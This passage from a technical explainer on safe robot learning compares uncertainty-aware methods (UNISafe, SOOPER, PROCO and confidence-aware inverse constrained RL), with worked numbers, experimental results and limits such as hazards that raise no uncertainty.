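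A designer can instead measure how unfamiliar a state is by estimating how often similar states occur in the training data. This can fail inside a world model, because the model may imagine a familiar situation in place of an unfamiliar one. In one of Seo and colleagues' examples, the world model imagined a car entering a hazard that was not in its training data, and the imagined car jumped to a safe place. In a related test, they trained only on recordings of a simulated car that never entered the forbidden area. The safety critic classified 44% of unsafe states as safe when it was based on the familiarity of states, 12% when it was based on the familiarity of states and actions together, and 5% when it was based on disagreement.

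Either measure needs a threshold, which designers can calibrate on held-out data. Seo and colleagues use the same ranking method as Feldman and colleagues, but on ordinary recordings instead of recorded errors. For their real robot, they took 30 held-out trajectories and found the level of doubt that 90% of the steps in each one stayed below. The threshold is the 28th smallest of these levels. For a new trajectory from the same source, there is then at least a 90% chance that at least 90% of the steps stay below the threshold. This limits false alarms on familiar behaviour, but not missed hazards.

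In the car test, the calibrated threshold misclassified 5% of unsafe states and 7% of safe ones. Raising the threshold by 0.3 increased the share of unsafe states misclassified to 56%. Lowering it by 0.3 reduced that share only to 3% and increased the share of safe states misclassified to 15%.

### Errors without doubt

Many labels can contain the same mistake, as when the table-clearing arm always blocks the camera's view of the same contact. Five models trained on such labels will all predict that the contact is safe. The state is familiar because the arm passes through it all the time, and the held-out labels contain the same mistake. All three checks therefore support the wrong answer. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a world model's predictions can similarly be biased even in familiar situations.

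Adding a penalty for uncertainty can even push a robot towards such errors. Suppose all five models predict, with little uncertainty, a cost of 0.1 per step for the dining-room strip, and the short route earns a reward of only 7, compared with 8 for the safe one. Without the penalty, the robot takes the safe route because it earns more. With $\beta=3$, the safe route costs 7 and exceeds the budget, while the short route still costs 2, so the penalty causes the robot to drive through the chairs.

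### UNISafe and the Jenga tower

Seo and colleagues' system, UNISafe, treats doubt above the threshold as a failure. It extends the latent safety filter of Nakamura and colleagues by replacing the classifier's margin with

$$\tilde\ell=\min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon-u)\},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the threshold and $\kappa$ a positive constant. The margin is negative if the classifier recognises a failure or if the prediction is too doubtful. The critic then learns to avoid states from which the robot can't escape either outcome. If even the backup action is too doubtful, the robot can stop and ask for help.

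The main hardware test used Jenga, in which a robot arm pulls a block from a tower and places it on top. The 720 training trajectories consisted of 480 successes, 90 failures and 150 random movements that didn't touch the tower. These can't cover all the ways a tower can fall. Seo and colleagues then replayed the actions from 50 runs in which the tower had collapsed, using a filter to correct the actions. The tower fell in 8% of the replays with UNISafe and in 82% with a filter that didn't account for uncertainty, even though the researchers had given the second filter a stricter safety threshold to make the comparison fairer.

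Because every replayed run had ended in a collapse, this test says little about false alarms. A simulated task gives a better idea of the price. The robot had to remove the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one, from 1,000 starting positions:

| Filter | Succeeded safely | Failed | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Ignores doubt | 68% | 30% | 1% |
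| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe, with randomness counted as doubt | 54% | 18% | 28% |

UNISafe overrode the policy on 38% of steps, compared with 7% for the filter that did not account for uncertainty. Counting randomness as uncertainty prevented slightly more failures, but the robot succeeded less often than with no filter.

Seo and colleagues also trained a policy on the same task, subtracting 0.5 times the uncertainty from the reward. The policy failed in 63% of runs. Adding UNISafe as a filter reduced the failure rate to 26%, but a third of the runs then didn't finish. They tested only one penalty weight and no separate cost, so a policy trained with a constraint on such a cost might do better.

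Accounting for uncertainty helps less as the data improves. In another driving test, the recordings included 1,000 careful trajectories and a varying number of random ones, some of which entered the hazard. With no random trajectories, UNISafe had a balanced accuracy of 84%, while the filter that ignored uncertainty had 50%, no better than guessing. With 500 random trajectories, both reached 97%.

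Unfamiliar situations aren't always dangerous, however. In these driving tests, the car could safely leave the mapped area to avoid the hazard, but everything outside was unfamiliar and would have been penalized. Seo and colleagues used the car's true position to switch off the penalty there. A robot in a new kitchen would have no such exemption, so it could be penalized for safe actions.

UNISafe's formal guarantee covers only the rate of false alarms on familiar data, not how often the whole system fails. It also depends on new trajectories coming from the same source as the held-out ones.

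### A trusted policy to fall back on

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, a method that penalizes uncertainty while the robot is still learning. SOOPER starts with a cautious policy that the designers trust, such as one trained in a simulator. Before each step, it adds the cost so far to a forecast of the cost if the robot takes the proposed action and then follows the cautious policy. The forecast adds $\lambda_p\lVert\sigma\rVert$ to the cost of every step, where $\sigma$ is the uncertainty about the robot's next state. If this total reaches the budget, the cautious policy takes over. With a budget of 5 and a cost of 2 so far, the robot takes the proposed action if the forecast is 2.5 but switches to the cautious policy if it is 3.5.

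Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every training episode satisfies the constraint on expected cost. The proof assumes that the robot's true motion always lies within the model's error bars and that the cautious policy is safe under every motion the initial model considers plausible. It also assumes that the motion, reward and cost change smoothly, with known limits. The proof uses the weight

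$$\lambda_p=\bar C\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\frac{(1+\sqrt n)\,\beta_N}{\sigma_\omega},$$

where $n$ is the number of state variables, $\sigma_\omega$ the random noise in the motion, $\beta_N$ the width of the error bars and $\bar C$ a bound that is at least the maximum cost. With $\gamma=0.99$, $n=4$, $\sigma_\omega=0.1$ and the other two set to 1, $\lambda_p$ is 2,970. A doubt of just 0.001 then adds about 3 to the cost of a step, so a robot with a budget of 5 would hand over to the cautious policy almost immediately.

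Penalizing uncertainty also tends to preserve it, because the robot never visits the places it would need to learn about. SOOPER therefore adds a bonus for uncertainty to the reward, while the predicted cost limits how far the robot can pursue that bonus. As the model improves, the cautious policy has to take over less often.

In five simulated tasks, the robot's real motion differed from the motion on which the cautious policy had trained. SOOPER satisfied the constraint throughout training in all five, and earned about as much reward as any competing method that satisfied it, or more. Wendl and colleagues then trained a small, real remote-controlled race car, with three tyres as obstacles. Over five training runs, the car satisfied the constraint throughout and ended with about twice the cautious policy's reward.

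This method models uncertainty about where the robot will go. The proof assumes the cost is correct, so if the cost misses a hazard, the car can drive into it while staying within its budget, even when the prediction of where the car will go is certain.

### Costs that are too strict on purpose

Xue and colleagues built PROCO for recordings with few or no violations. It has a language model use a description of the hazard to write a deliberately strict cost as code. The code must flag every one of 100 known unsafe samples and 10% to 30% of the recorded safe ones. If it doesn't, the language model gets the results and tries again.

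In one task, the description defined anything within 0.3 metres of a hazard as unsafe. The first version of the code used that distance, with a small margin around pillars, and flagged only 2% of safe samples. The second used 0.6 metres for hazards and flagged 40% of safe samples. The third used 0.45 metres and was accepted. For a walking robot with a speed limit, a margin of 5% below the limit still missed 2 of the 100 unsafe samples, because the speed recorded at the end of a step can differ from the speed during it. The final version used a 15% margin.

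PROCO also trains several models of the robot's motion and keeps the best five. It counts an imagined step as unsafe if any of the five predicts an unsafe state. Xue and colleagues prove that this identifies every state from which failure is unavoidable, provided that failure follows within a fixed number of steps and the true motion is always among the predictions. They acknowledge that the second condition rarely holds exactly. They also prove a weaker result that needs no assumption about the motion models. Adding PROCO to an existing method won't make that method's critic underestimate the danger of recorded states more than it already did, but this doesn't guarantee safety.

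Adding PROCO to the method that had produced no safe policies reduced the average cost from 10.70 to 0.60, where 1 or less counted as safe. When the language model didn't have to be stricter than the description, the average cost was 1.51 and the reward was 0.17 instead of 0.14. The extra strictness therefore removed more than half of the remaining cost with little further loss of reward.

Long predictions were unsafe to use even with five motion models. PROCO normally predicts one step ahead, and when it predicted five, the average cost rose from 0.60 to 4.41. Most of the increase came from navigation tasks, where the robot's surroundings are harder to predict. The cost barely rose in the speed-limit tasks.

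### Constraints at a chosen confidence

When a robot infers a constraint from demonstrations, its uncertainty about the constraint should depend on how many demonstrations it has. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lets the designer choose a confidence level, such as 90%. The method is designed to return a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that probability.

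Let $\phi(\tau)$ be the share of people who would judge trajectory $\tau$ safe. A neural network compares $\tau$ with every demonstration and produces a beta distribution over $\phi(\tau)$, whose two parameters work like counts of evidence for and against safety. The method uses a cautious value, which $\phi(\tau)$ exceeds with 90% probability, instead of the average. If there are 4 cases for safety and none against, the average is 0.83 but the cautious value is 0.63. With 19 cases for safety and none against, the cautious value rises to 0.89. More demonstrations therefore loosen the constraint while the required confidence stays at 90%.

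The designer also sets a minimum reward. If the best policy under the cautious constraint earns less, the method reports that there are too few demonstrations, and the designer can collect more. This is more sensible than lowering the confidence level, which would only hide the lack of evidence.

The method assumes that the demonstrators behaved optimally and that their reward is known. The stated confidence also depends on the beta distribution being right. The demonstrations contain no evidence about the hot pan at the back of the table, so the result there depends on how the network generalises.

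More demonstrations reduce uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge, but not uncertainty that comes from randomness in the environment. Xu and Liu (2024) argue in *Uncertainty-aware Constraint Inference in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that constraint inference should model both kinds during training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* lists their approach among methods for demonstrations that cover only part of the environment.

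### Harms that raise no doubt

Penalizing uncertainty doesn't help with the scalds from hot tea that a contact-only cost leaves out. If the recordings include plenty of pouring beside a guest, all five cost models confidently assign it a cost of zero, so raising $\beta$ adds nothing. With PROCO, someone could mention scalding in the description, but PROCO works only if the robot's observations contain enough information to calculate the cost, so the description wouldn't help a robot that can't tell hot tea from cold.

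If the recordings include no pouring, UNISafe might well prevent the arm from pouring at all, because the movement is unfamiliar. That would protect the guest by accident. But the owner wants tea, so the designers would record some pouring to remove the false alarm. Pouring would then be familiar, and UNISafe would no longer protect the guest unless somebody had labelled the scalds.
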